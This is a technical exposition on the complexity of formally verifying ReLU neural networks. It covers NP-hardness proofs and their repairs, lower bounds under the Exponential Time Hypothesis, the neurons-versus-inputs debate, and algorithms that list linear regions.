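Setting ε = 1/2 in the original gadget and subtracting 1/2 gives the repaired one. The original has its largest values at 0 and 1, so an upper limit on z cannot single out those points, but requiring z to be at least ε would have done so.

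According to Sälzer and Lange, Katz and colleagues repaired their own gadget slightly differently in the extended version of their paper. Another early hardness proof, by Ruan and colleagues, failed for a similar reason. It represented truth values by the signs of numbers, but adding the same amount to two numbers with the same sign can give results with different signs. For example, adding 2 to −3 and −1 gives −1 and 1.

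The repaired gadget completes the reduction. The output constraints are y = 3 and zᵢ = 0 for each of the four inputs. A satisfying assignment, written as zeros and ones, meets all of them. Conversely, any input that meets them consists of zeros and ones and makes every clause true. Constructing the network takes polynomial time, so reachability is NP-hard. Together with the membership proof, this shows that reachability is NP-complete.

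### One output, and the size of the network

This network has five outputs, one for the clauses and one for each gadget. Sälzer and Lange merge them into a single output by adding the distances from 1/2 and subtracting the clause neurons. For a formula with v variables, the result is

y = Σᵢ [ReLU(1/2 − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − qⱼ₁ − qⱼ₂ − qⱼ₃),

where i runs over the variables and j over the clauses. The inputs must lie between 0 and 1, and the output constraint is y = v/2.

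Each distance is at most 1/2, with equality only if xᵢ is 0 or 1, and the clause neurons can only lower the output. So y never exceeds v/2, and it equals v/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. For the example formula, the target v/2 is 2.

The bounds on the inputs are now necessary, because an input far outside them could compensate for several fractional ones. At (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 5/2), for example, the distances from 1/2 are 0, 0, 0 and 2, and all three clause neurons output zero. The network therefore outputs 2, although the point does not represent an assignment.

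A formula with v variables and c clauses gives a network with one hidden layer, v inputs and 2v + c ReLU neurons. In the example, d = 4 and m = 8 + 3 = 11.

Even estimating the network's largest output with an error below 1/2 is NP-hard, so the hardness does not depend on telling apart nearly equal outputs. This holds at least if each clause contains three different variables, which 3-SAT can require without becoming easier. If the formula is unsatisfiable, rounding each coordinate of any allowed input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that makes some clause false. If rounding moves that clause's three inputs by a total of δ, the sum of the distances from 1/2 is at least δ below its maximum, and the clause's neuron subtracts at least 1 − δ. The output is therefore at most v/2 − 1. If the formula is satisfiable, the largest output is exactly v/2, so an estimate with an error below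 1/2 would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

### A lower bound on the running time

Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the reduction also rules out running times like 2^√m, though the argument needs one extra step.

An algorithm that decided reachability in 2^o(m) time, up to a polynomial factor in N, would solve 3-SAT in 2^o(2v + c) time through the reduction. The ETH rules out only 2^o(v) time, and c can be much larger than v. With 100 variables there are 1,293,600 possible clauses on three different variables, so the network could have more than a million neurons. An algorithm that took 2^√m steps would then take about 2^1137, far more than the 2^100 needed to try every assignment.

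The sparsification lemma, which Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane proved in 2001, closes this gap. For any δ > 0, it lets one rewrite a 3-SAT formula with v variables as an "or" of at most 2^(δv) formulas, each with at most C · v clauses, where C depends only on δ. The rewriting takes about 2^(δv) time. Each of these formulas gives a network with at most (2 + C) · v neurons, on which the supposed algorithm takes 2^o(v) time. Checking all of them takes about 2^(δv + o(v)) time. Since δ can be as small as one likes, this contradicts the ETH.

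If the ETH holds, no algorithm decides reachability in 2^o(m) time. Researchers also write this bound as 2^Ω(m), where Ω(m) means at least a positive constant times m. Trying all 2^m activation patterns is therefore optimal up to the constant factor in the exponent. This factor can still matter a great deal. The example network has 2^11 = 2,048 conceivable patterns, but checking the formula directly takes only sixteen assignments. Since d grows with m in these networks, the bound does not show whether m or d causes the long running time.

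Froese and colleagues (2024) prove a bound of the same form for deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. Under the ETH, no algorithm can decide this in 2^o(m + d) time. Their proof starts from a colouring problem for which such a bound was already known, so it does not need its own sparsification step.

### Restricting the weights and the connections

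The networks built from formulas are very different from trained ones, particularly because they use a few specific weights and biases, such as −1, 0, 1/2 and 1. To address this concern, Sälzer and Lange prove separately that for any positive rational numbers a and b, reachability remains NP-hard even if all weights and biases are −a, 0 or b.

The proof adapts the truth values to the available weights. "True" becomes 1/a and "false" becomes −b/a². The gadget that enforces them computes

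b − a · ReLU(−a · x) − a · ReLU(b · x),

which is zero only at these two points. With a = b = 1 it reduces to 1 − |x|, and the truth values are 1 and −1. Each variable has a second input for its negation, and another gadget forces the two inputs to add up to zero. The clauses also need some larger constants, which the network produces with chains of neurons that each multiply by −a.

These chains make the network deeper. It has six hidden layers and 2v + 1 outputs, so the theorem does not cover networks with both restricted weights and a single hidden layer. The proof also uses identity neurons, which pass on their sum without applying ReLU. Two ReLU neurons can usually replace an identity neuron, because s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s). But the replacement needs the negative of every weight and bias, and these are available only if a = b. For networks with ReLU in every hidden neuron, the proof therefore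 covers the values −a, 0 and a. This includes networks that use only −1, 0 and 1, a format that engineers use to save memory.

If a = b, the weight zero is not needed either, as long as the input constraints can relate several inputs to each other. The two inputs for a variable are negatives of each other, so giving both the same weight cancels them, which has the same effect as a weight of zero.

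Sälzer and Lange conclude that any practically relevant class of networks is unlikely to have an efficient reachability test. Their theorems support this for classes defined by a list of permitted weights or a limit on depth. They give weaker support for classes defined by how the networks were trained, because a training method may never produce the hard examples.

Sälzer and Lange show that reachability is still NP-hard when the connections are restricted so that every ReLU neuron reads a single number. They keep the Boolean gadgets, whose neurons each read one input, and replace the clause neurons with constraints on the outputs. For each clause, one output is the plain sum q₁ + q₂ + q₃, which must be at least 1.

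The extended version of their article contains a slip here. It adds all the gadget outputs and requires only that the total be zero, without bounding the inputs. The gadget outputs 1/2 for an input of 3/2 and −1/2 for an input of 1/2, so these outputs can cancel. The 2021 version avoids this problem by keeping the gadget outputs separate.

Their construction uses identity neurons to carry the inputs to the clause sums, and they state that the result does not extend to networks in which every hidden neuron applies ReLU. In fact it does, because the two neurons of a gadget already determine the input:

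xᵢ = 1/2 + ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2) − ReLU(1/2 − xᵢ).

The output layer can therefore compute every clause sum from the gadgets alone. The network has one hidden layer of exactly 2v neurons, regardless of the number of clauses, so the ETH implies the 2^Ω(m) bound for these networks without the sparsification lemma, but the verification problem needs one output constraint for each clause.

### Hardness for every region of inputs

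In the single-output network for 3-SAT, the assignments are the corners of a cube, and the input constraints keep the inputs inside it. The problem is still hard without these constraints. Froese and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, one output and no biases, it is NP-complete to decide whether f(x) > 0 for some x in ℝ^d, the set of all inputs with d real coordinates.

The reduction is from a problem called Positive Cut. An instance is a graph whose edges have integer weights, which may be negative. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between the groups. The problem is to decide whether some cut has positive weight.

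The network has one input xᵢ for each vertex i and two neurons for each edge. If wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between i and j, it computes

f(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ · [ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all edges. The bracket equals the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ. Given a cut, set xᵢ = 1 for the vertices in one group and xᵢ = 0 for those in the other. The distance is then 1 for edges that cross the cut and 0 for all others, so f(x) is the weight of the cut. A cut of positive weight therefore gives an input with a positive output.

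The harder direction concerns inputs that are not zeros and ones. For example, with three vertices, weights w₁₂ = 2, w₂₃ = −1 and w₁₃ = −2, and the input (0, 3, 1), the network outputs 2 · 3 − 1 · 2 − 2 · 1 = 2. The inputs can be read as the positions of the vertices on a line. A point between 0 and 1 separates vertex 1 from the other two, a cut of weight 2 − 2 = 0. A point between 1 and 3 separates vertex 2 from the other two, a cut of weight 2 − 1 = 1. Multiplying each cut's weight by the length of its gap and adding the results gives the same output, 0 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 2.

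The same calculation works for every graph and every input, because the distance between two vertices is the total length of the gaps between them. The output is a sum of cut weights, each multiplied by the length of a gap. Lengths are never negative, so if the output is positive, at least one cut has positive weight. This also holds for fractional inputs, so the construction needs no Boolean gadget.

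Froese and colleagues prove that Positive Cut is NP-complete by a reduction from Densest Cut, the problem of deciding whether a graph has a cut in which more than a given fraction a/b of the separated vertex pairs are edges. Up to a common factor, each edge gets weight b − a and each missing edge gets weight −a, so a cut has positive weight exactly when its fraction exceeds a/b. The weighted graph has an edge between every two of its n vertices, so the network has n inputs and n(n − 1) neurons. Because the number of neurons grows quadratically with the number of inputs, this reduction could at best give a lower bound of about 2^√m, which is weaker than the one from 3-SAT.

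This reduction works for almost any input set. In a network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Adjusting the biases can move the origin to any point z and change the threshold from 0 to any number t. Froese and colleagues conclude that verifying f(x) ≤ t is coNP-hard on every input set that contains a ball, however small. Checking robustness to only tiny changes in an image is therefore no easier in the worst case.

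Sälzer and Lange had already settled the case of one hidden layer and one output for inputs in the unit cube, although Froese and colleagues describe it as previously open. The new part is the freedom in choosing the input set. Kulmburg and Althoff had also proved an equivalent result in 2021, about whether one zonotope (a shape obtained by adding line segments together) contains another. Froese and colleagues acknowledge this and regard their own proof as more direct.

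The cut network also shows that the problem is hard with a single hidden layer and a single output even when each hidden neuron depends on exactly two inputs, a case that Sälzer and Lange had left open. The problem becomes easy if each neuron depends on only one input and the constraints bound each input separately. The output is then a sum of functions of one variable each, so optimizing over one input at a time gives its largest and smallest values, and the network reaches every value in between.

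## "NP-complete in the hidden neurons" and "NP-complete in the input dimensions": what the two claims mean

In the networks built from 3-SAT formulas, the numbers of inputs and hidden neurons grow together, so the NP-hardness proof does not show which of the two makes verification hard. Several authors still attribute the hardness to one of them.

### Where the two claims come from

The source cited for the claim about hidden neurons is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). Its theorem states that deciding whether some input to a given network satisfies a given property is NP-complete, and does not mention the number of neurons. Hidden neurons come up in a separate remark that a solver that treats each ReLU as an either-or choice may have to split a network with n ReLU neurons into 2^n subproblems, which Katz and colleagues observed in practice. They also attribute the difficulty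 of verification to the activation functions, which make the problem non-convex. This comes close to a claim about neurons, but it does not concern NP-completeness.

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) draw the contrast with input dimensions a year later in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. They present DeepGO, a tool that searches over the inputs and does not split on neurons. They list "lower computational complexity" among its advantages, and explain this as "NP-completeness with respect to the input dimensions to be changed" rather than to the number of hidden neurons. They add that there are usually far more hidden neurons than inputs.

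Huang, Ruan and six co-authors repeated the contrast in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They write that Katz and colleagues measure the complexity of verification by the number of hidden neurons, that Ruan and colleagues measure it by the number of input dimensions, and that the problem is NP-complete in both cases. They justify the first measure by saying that the constraints contain two variables for every hidden neuron. Reluplex does use two, one for the neuron's sum and one for its output. But extra variables alone do not make an LP hard, and the exponential running time comes from splitting each neuron into an active and an inactive case.

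Sälzer and Lange made a more careful claim about neurons in 2021. They concluded that the number of ReLU neurons is the parameter responsible for NP-hardness. Their evidence was that reachability takes polynomial time when this number is bounded. They left open whether bounding another quantity, such as the number of inputs, would have the same effect.

The claim about inputs counts only the input dimensions "to be changed". In one set of experiments, Ruan and colleagues let 8 pixels of a 14 by 14 image vary and held the other 188 fixed. A fixed input only adds a constant to each sum, which the biases can absorb, so the problem effectively has 8 inputs rather than 196. When comparing the two claims, it is therefore fair to let d count only the inputs that can vary.

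### Three readings of "NP-complete in k"

NP-completeness describes a whole problem as the bit length N grows, so the phrase "NP-complete in k" has no standard meaning. It could mean any of the following:

- k grows in the instances that the hardness proof constructs;
- k is in the exponent of some algorithm's running time;
- the problem becomes easy when k is fixed.

If "NP-complete in" refers to the hard instances, both claims are true. The network that Ruan and colleagues construct from a formula has v inputs and 2v + c hidden neurons, as many as Sälzer and Lange's single-output network. Froese and colleagues (2026) point out that standard NP-hardness reductions let the number of inputs grow without restriction.

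If the phrase is about running time, it describes an algorithm rather than the problem. Ruan and colleagues probably meant it this way, since they write that all the methods they compare are "in the same complexity class, NP", although NP is a class of problems. Trying every activation pattern of m hidden neurons means solving 2^m linear programs. DeepGO nests a search over one input inside a search over another, so if each search needs T evaluations of the network, d inputs may need T^d evaluations.

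Either T^d or 2^m can be smaller, depending on the instance. If T = 100 and 8 pixels vary, T^d is 10^16, or about 2^53, which is less than 2^m for any network with at least 54 hidden neurons. If 784 pixels vary, T^d is about 2^5209, and trying every pattern would take far less computation for a network with 300 hidden neurons. The comparison is rough because DeepGO computes its bounds only up to an error tolerance, and T depends on this tolerance and on how steep the function is. DeepGO may well be faster on a given network, but this does not put verification in a lower complexity class.

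An exponent can also reflect a weakness of the algorithm. Consider the problem of deciding whether a single ReLU layer with m neurons and d input dimensions ever maps two different inputs to the same output. The exponential part of an earlier algorithm's running time was the smaller of 2^m and m^d, which suggested that d belongs in the exponent of m. Froese and colleagues (2024) then reduced m^d to (d + 1)^d. Their algorithm makes neurons active one after another and stops after at most d steps. Helly's theorem, a result about intersections of convex sets, guarantees that it needs to try at most d + 1 neurons at each step. For 300 neurons and five input dimensions, m^d is about 2.4 · 10^12, while (d + 1)^d is 7,776.

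The two claims can be distinguished only by what happens when k is fixed. Verification becomes easy if the number of hidden neurons is fixed. If the number of inputs is fixed, the difficulty depends on the depth. Froese and colleagues (2026) show that verification then takes polynomial time if the number of layers is also fixed, but that it is NP-hard even for a single input if the depth is unrestricted.

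### Few neurons, many inputs

Solving an LP for each activation pattern takes 2^m · poly(N) time, so verification is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of hidden neurons. Each additional neuron doubles the number of LPs, while additional inputs only make each LP larger. For example, a network with 20 hidden neurons that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs and 2^20 activation patterns, so verifying it requires solving about a million large LPs.

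Verifying a network with no ReLU neurons takes only one linear program, as Wurm notes for networks whose neurons just output their sums. A large number of inputs is therefore not enough to make verification hard, which is the best argument for tying the hardness to neurons.

Here, having many inputs does not make the problem hard, because the inputs are continuous and the constraints on them are linear. If each input had to be 0 or 1, the LP would become an integer program, and deciding whether it has a solution would be NP-complete even without hidden neurons. The 3-SAT reduction has to use neurons to force each input to be 0 or 1, two per input in the repaired gadget of Sälzer and Lange, so the networks it builds need more neurons as the number of inputs grows.

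Geometry also limits how many input dimensions a few neurons can use. If the first hidden layer has w neurons, the output depends on the input only through the w weighted sums that these neurons receive. The matrix W₁ has w rows, so moving the input along any of at least d − w independent directions leaves these sums, and hence the output, unchanged.

For example, take 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 and a first layer with two neurons. Let p be the sum of the first 500 inputs and q the sum of the other 500, and let the neurons compute

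ReLU(p + q − 500) and ReLU(p − q).

Raising x₁ by 0.1 and lowering x₂ by 0.1 changes neither p nor q, so it cannot change the output. p and q can each take any value between 0 and 500, independently of each other, so verifying this network on a 1,000-dimensional cube is the same as verifying a network with the two inputs p and q on a square.

A set described by few inequalities in 1,000 dimensions can require a great many once it is projected onto a few weighted sums. The algorithm can avoid computing this projection by keeping the original inputs as variables in the LP and adding the equations that define the sums.

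Bounding m is enough to make verification tractable because a network with few neurons responds to few directions of the input. Bounding d may not be enough, because a network with few inputs can still have any number of neurons.

In practice, fewer than m neurons often need a case split. A hidden neuron is unstable if the computed bounds on its sum do not determine whether it is active or inactive. For instance, with inputs between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) is always active and needs no split. If simple interval arithmetic leaves only u neurons unstable, 2^u LPs are enough, and u can be much smaller than m. Katz and colleagues report that many ReLUs could be ignored or discarded during their searches. They proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, where trying all 2^300 patterns would have been infeasible.

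### The case for counting inputs

These collision-avoidance networks also show why someone might prefer to count inputs. Each has 300 neurons but only five inputs, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. The bound of 2^300 holds for any network with 300 neurons, however many inputs it has, but five inputs may produce only a small fraction of those patterns. For instance, a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons has at most 500,501 linear regions, compared with 2^1000 conceivable patterns.

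Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, prove that verifying networks with one hidden layer takes time polynomial in the number of neurons if everything else about the problem, including the number of inputs, is held fixed. They prove the same for Two-Level Lattice networks, an architecture that computes a maximum of minimums of affine functions. These results are consistent with the lower bound of 2^Ω(m) under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because the networks behind that bound have more inputs the more neurons they have. A phrase like "exponential in the neurons" therefore means little unless one also specifies what happens to the number of inputs.

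Ruan and colleagues supported their claim with experiments on six networks with two inputs. They compared DeepGO with Reluplex and with Sherlock, a tool based on mixed-integer programming.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Sherlock | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
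| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

DeepGO took less time on the network with 1,000 neurons than on either network with 500, so the number of neurons clearly did not determine its running time. The times for the other two tools come from an earlier paper and were measured on a more powerful computer, so the hardware does not explain DeepGO's lead. The experiments support the claim that DeepGO handles many neurons well. But all six networks have two inputs, so the experiments cannot show how its running time grows with the number of inputs, which appears in the exponent of its complexity.

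### The proof of Ruan and colleagues

Ruan and colleagues also offered a proof of NP-completeness in the long version of their conference paper, but its membership argument and its reduction from 3-SAT both have gaps.

For membership in NP, they guess which inputs must change to get from the original input to the optimum, and in what order. They then apply their one-dimensional search to these inputs one at a time. If this means nesting the searches, the running time is still T^d, and guessing the order does not make it polynomial. If it means running the searches one after another, they can miss the optimum. Consider minimising

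2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2 · ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

on the unit square, starting from (0, 0), where the value is 0. Changing only x₁ to some t > 0 raises the value to t, and the same holds for x₂. Both searches therefore stay at (0, 0), although the value at (1, 1) is −2.

A simpler guess would have been an input close to the optimum. Their problem allows an error ε, and they assume a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast the output can change, so an input close enough to the optimum is an adequate certificate. Writing it down takes only about log₂(K/ε) bits per coordinate, plus a little more if there are many coordinates. For ReLU networks, the activation pattern gives an exact certificate anyway.

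The hardness proof starts with one input for each variable of a 3-SAT formula. A positive input stands for "true" and a negative one for "false". In the first hidden layer, two neurons per variable compute ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ). In the second, one neuron per clause adds up the three values that match the parts of the clause, using ReLU(xᵢ) for a variable and ReLU(−xᵢ) for its negation. Its output sⱼ is positive if the clause is true and zero if it is false. The final quantity is

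g(x) = max(−s₁, …, −s_c),

which is negative if all clauses are true and zero if at least one is false.

Ruan and colleagues claim that the formula is satisfiable exactly when g cannot reach 0. But if g never reaches 0, every assignment makes the formula true, whereas satisfiability requires only one that does. The formula with the single clause X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃ is satisfiable, yet the input (−1, −1, −1) gives g = 0. Setting all inputs to zero gives g = 0 for every formula, so their test would classify every formula as unsatisfiable.

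The proof works if the question is instead whether g can be negative. A satisfying assignment, written with 1 for true and −1 for false, makes every sⱼ at least 1, so g is at most −1. Conversely, if g(x) < 0, every clause has a part whose value is positive, so the signs of the inputs give a satisfying assignment. An input of exactly zero contributes to no clause, so its variable can be true or false. On inputs between −1 and 1, the minimum of g is therefore at most −1 if the formula is satisfiable, and 0 otherwise. Because of this gap, the problem remains NP-hard for any error tolerance below 1/2.

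Sälzer and Lange raised a different objection, mentioned earlier, that the proof represents truth values by signs, which addition does not preserve. Their 2021 article lists the conference paper and its long version separately and directs this objection at the long version, which makes the claim about input dimensions.

The objection does not apply to the construction just described. The network separates the positive and negative parts of each input before adding, so it adds only non-negative numbers, which cannot cancel. Sälzer and Lange may have read a version with a different construction. The proof does contain a smaller mistake about signs. It rounds an input of zero to 1 and claims that this never affects whether g is zero, but for X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃, g is 0 at (0, 0, 0) and −3 at (1, 1, 1). The repaired proof does not need this claim.

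Even the repaired proof does not tie the hardness to inputs rather than neurons. The sums in the second hidden layer are never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the output layer can compute them directly. This leaves d = v inputs and a single hidden layer of m = 2v neurons. Since m = 2d, any lower bound from these networks in terms of d is also a lower bound in terms of m, with a different constant. Isolating the effect of the inputs requires a reduction in which d stays small while the formula or graph it starts from grows.

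## Few inputs and few layers: verification by listing linear regions

When a network has few inputs, most of the 2^m activation patterns never occur. An algorithm that finds the patterns that do occur and solves an LP only for those can be much faster than one that tries all 2^m. The time saved depends on how many linear regions the network can have.

### How many regions one hidden layer can produce

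The inputs for which a neuron in the first hidden layer receives exactly zero form a hyperplane, which is a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3, and in general a flat set with one dimension less than the input space. The neuron is active on one side of its hyperplane and inactive on the other. (A neuron whose weights are all zero has no hyperplane and never changes its state.)

A single hidden layer of m neurons divides the input space along at most m hyperplanes, which form a hyperplane arrangement. Within each piece, no neuron switches between active and inactive, so the pieces are exactly the linear regions.

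To bound their number, add the hyperplanes one at a time. The new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the m − 1 earlier ones cut it into pieces. Each of these pieces splits one existing region in two. If r(m, d) is the largest possible number of regions, then

r(m, d) = r(m − 1, d) + r(m − 1, d − 1).

The binomial coefficients C(m, i), which count the ways to choose i of m neurons, follow the same rule, and this gives

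r(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d).

For 50 neurons and two inputs, the sum is 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276.

| Inputs d | Largest number of regions for m = 50 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 10 | about 1.3 · 10^10 |
| 25 | about 6.3 · 10^14 |
| 50 or more | 2^50, about 1.1 · 10^15 |

For a fixed number of inputs, the bound grows like m^d/d!, which is polynomial in the number of neurons. But the bound approaches 2^m as d grows. With 25 inputs, more than half of all patterns can occur, and the bound equals 2^m once d reaches m.

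The example network has three neurons and two inputs, so the bound is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. It has only four, because its first two neurons share the line x₁ = x₂. This line and the third neuron's line, x₁ + x₂ = 1, are the diagonals of the unit square, and they cut it into four triangles that meet at (1/2, 1/2).

| Triangle | Corners other than (1/2, 1/2) | Active neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
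| bottom | (0, 0), (1, 0) | 1 | x₁ − x₂ |
| right | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1 and 3 | 1 − 2x₂ |
| top | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 2 and 3 | 1 − 2x₁ |
| left | (0, 0), (0, 1) | 2 | x₂ − x₁ |

Proving that the output stays below 5/4 now takes four LPs instead of eight. The four patterns that occur only on the diagonal need no separate LPs, because every point of the diagonal lies on an edge of a triangle, and each triangle's LP includes its edges.

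### Finding the regions

The bound does not identify which 1,276 of the 10^15 patterns occur. Ferlez and Shoukry stress that their results also depend on a method for finding these patterns in polynomial time.

One such method starts with the whole input space as a single region and adds the hyperplanes one by one. For each region found so far, it solves two LPs to check whether the new hyperplane passes through the region's interior, and if so, it splits the region in two. Adding a hyperplane never reduces the number of regions, so no intermediate list is longer than the final one. If there are R regions at the end, the method solves at most 2mR LPs, which is 127,600 for 50 neurons and two inputs.

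Ferlez and Shoukry use reverse search, a method that Avis and Fukuda published in 1996. It moves from region to region by crossing one hyperplane at a time. A fixed rule assigns each region a single route from the starting region, so the algorithm can count each region once without storing the regions it has visited. According to *Accelerating ERM for data-driven algorithm design using output-sensitive techniques* (2022), reverse search takes time proportional to d · m · R, multiplied by the time to solve one LP. It therefore runs faster on arrangements with fewer regions than the bound allows.

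Testing all 2^m patterns is not always wasteful, though. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) notes that the number of regions is often close to 2^m when there are fewer hyperplanes than input dimensions.

Once the regions are listed, verifying a network with one hidden layer takes one LP per region and output constraint. For one output and one output constraint, Ferlez and Shoukry bound the running time by a constant times d² · m^(d+2)/d!, multiplied by the time for one LP. This is polynomial in m when d is fixed. They multiply the cost of finding a region by the cost of computing its affine function, but each step happens only once per region, so the two costs can be added instead, which lowers the exponent to d + 1.

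Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. (#P is the class of problems that involve counting an instance's certificates, whereas NP problems involve only deciding whether one exists.) This is consistent with the polynomial running time, because their result lets the number of inputs grow.

Engineers list regions even though counting them is hard. *Hyperlyve* (2026), a tool that certifies the stability of controlled systems, lists them in parallel, and its developers call exact listing practical. Some properties can be verified with only a few of the regions. For example, a barrier certificate is a function that separates the states a system can start in from the unsafe ones, and its central condition concerns only the boundary between them. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) picks one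 initial state and one unsafe state and shortens the segment between them until it finds a region that the boundary crosses. The algorithm then follows the boundary into neighbouring regions and ignores the rest.

### Several hidden layers

A neuron in the second hidden layer does not have a single hyperplane, because the sum it receives is affine only within each region of the first layer. Suppose we subtract 1/2 from the output f of the example network and apply another ReLU:

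g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(f(x₁, x₂) − 1/2).

In the bottom triangle, the new neuron receives x₁ − x₂ − 1/2, so it switches along the line x₁ − x₂ = 1/2. In the right triangle, it receives 1/2 − 2x₂, so it switches along x₂ = 1/4. The two lines meet at (3/4, 1/4), so the boundary bends where it crosses the diagonal. It cuts off the corner (1, 0), and its mirror image cuts off (0, 1). Each of the four triangles splits in two, which gives eight regions.

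Froese and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for any number of hidden layers. The algorithm keeps a list of regions, each with the inequalities that define it and an affine map Ax + a that gives the sums received by the next layer's neurons. The list starts with one region, the whole input space, which has no inequalities and the map W₁x + b₁. For hidden layer k, the algorithm processes each region as follows.

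1. Set each component of Ax + a to zero, which gives at most w hyperplanes, and list the pieces into which they cut the input space.
2. Intersect each piece with the region by combining their inequalities. A component of Ax + a must be at least zero if its neuron is active and at most zero if it is inactive.
3. Drop the result if it is empty or not full-dimensional.
4. Otherwise, replace the rows of A and the entries of a that belong to inactive neurons with zeros, multiply both by Wₖ₊₁, and add bₖ₊₁ to the constant part. This gives the map for the next layer.

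In the bottom triangle, for example, the first layer's sums are x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂ − 1, and only the first neuron is active. Step 4 sets the other two sums to zero, applies the weights 1, 1 and −1, and adds the bias −1/2. The result is x₁ − x₂ − 1/2, as above.

Step 3 is necessary because the hyperplanes in step 1 extend beyond the region. If the bias were +1/2 instead of −1/2, the line for the bottom triangle would be x₁ − x₂ = −1/2, which lies outside the triangle. The neuron would be active throughout the triangle, and the piece on which it is inactive would be empty. An LP can test for this by finding the largest t for which some point satisfies every inequality by a margin of at least t, leaving out inequalities such as 0 ≥ 0 that hold everywhere. The piece is full-dimensional exactly when t can be positive.

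After the last hidden layer, each map gives the network's output on its region. For every region and every output constraint, the algorithm solves one LP to maximise the left side of the constraint over the allowed inputs in that region. The property holds if none of these maxima exceeds its limit. Proving that g is at most 1/2 on the unit square takes eight LPs. The maximum is 1/2 in the four regions next to the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 in the other four.

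The running time follows from the bound for one layer. With w neurons in d dimensions, each region splits into at most about w^d pieces. There are then about w^d regions after one hidden layer, w^(2d) after two, and w^(hd) after h. Everything else takes polynomial time per region:

- a region has at most hw inequalities besides those for the allowed inputs;
- the coefficients come from products of at most h + 1 weight matrices, so their number of digits grows only polynomially;
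- each test and each output constraint takes one LP.

The work for all layers is (w^d + w^(2d) + … + w^(hd)) · poly(N). The last layer dominates the sum, so Froese and colleagues state the running time as w^(hd) · poly(N). Elsewhere they write the exponent as O(hd), which is safer when h can grow, because the constant factor hidden in "about w^d" is multiplied by itself once per layer.

If h is fixed, the exponent depends only on d, so verification is in XP with the number of inputs as the parameter. Froese and colleagues show that d probably cannot be removed from the exponent. The exponent also grows with h, so the result gives no polynomial bound for networks of unrestricted depth, even with a single input.

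With two inputs and 50 neurons per layer, the bound is 1,276 regions for one hidden layer, about 1.6 million for two and 2.1 billion for three. The arrangement of the neurons can matter more than their number. With five inputs, the bound for 300 neurons is 2 · 10^10 regions in a single layer but about 2 · 10^38 in six layers of 50. The latter is far too many to list, though still far below the 2 · 10^90 conceivable patterns. Trained networks may have fewer regions than these upper bounds.

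The same list can also be used to find the network's largest output over the allowed inputs, which is the largest of the LP maxima, and its Lipschitz constant, which is that of the steepest affine map.

### Two-level lattice networks

The number of layers enters the exponent because the algorithm cuts every region again for each layer. Ferlez and Shoukry avoid this for two-level lattice networks. If ℓ₁, …, ℓₚ are affine functions and s₁, …, s_q are groups of them, the output is

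f(x) = max over j = 1, …, q of (min over ℓᵢ in sⱼ of ℓᵢ(x)).

The example network can be written this way with four affine functions in two groups:

f(x₁, x₂) = max{min(x₁ − x₂, 1 − 2x₂), min(x₂ − x₁, 1 − 2x₁)}.

At (3/4, 1/2), the minimums are 0 and −1/2, so the output is 0, as before.

The construction comes from an earlier paper by Ferlez and Shoukry, *AReN* (2019). It rests on the identity

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2,

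which four ReLU neurons can compute. Changing the second plus sign to a minus gives the minimum. For more than two numbers, the network works like a knockout tournament, comparing them in pairs and passing the winners on to the next round. The complete network first computes all p affine functions, then copies them to their groups through weights of 0 and 1, and finally takes the minimum of each group and the maximum of the results.

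Every continuous piecewise affine function f has a lattice form, so in principle every ReLU network can be converted to one. To find it, we divide the input space into regions where the order of the affine functions by value does not change. For each region, we group the affine function that equals f there with all those that are at least as large there. The minimum of the group equals f on that region and, because f is continuous, never exceeds f elsewhere. The maximum of these minimums over all groups is therefore f.

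The verification algorithm uses the same idea. Two affine functions can change order only where they are equal, so the hyperplanes given by the p(p − 1)/2 equations ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ divide the input space into regions where the order of all p functions is fixed. This order determines the minimum of each group and then the maximum, so on each region f equals one known ℓᵢ, and an LP can check it. In the example, the six equations give four different lines, which all pass through (1/2, 1/2). Together they cut each triangle in two, so the algorithm checks eight regions, although four would be enough.

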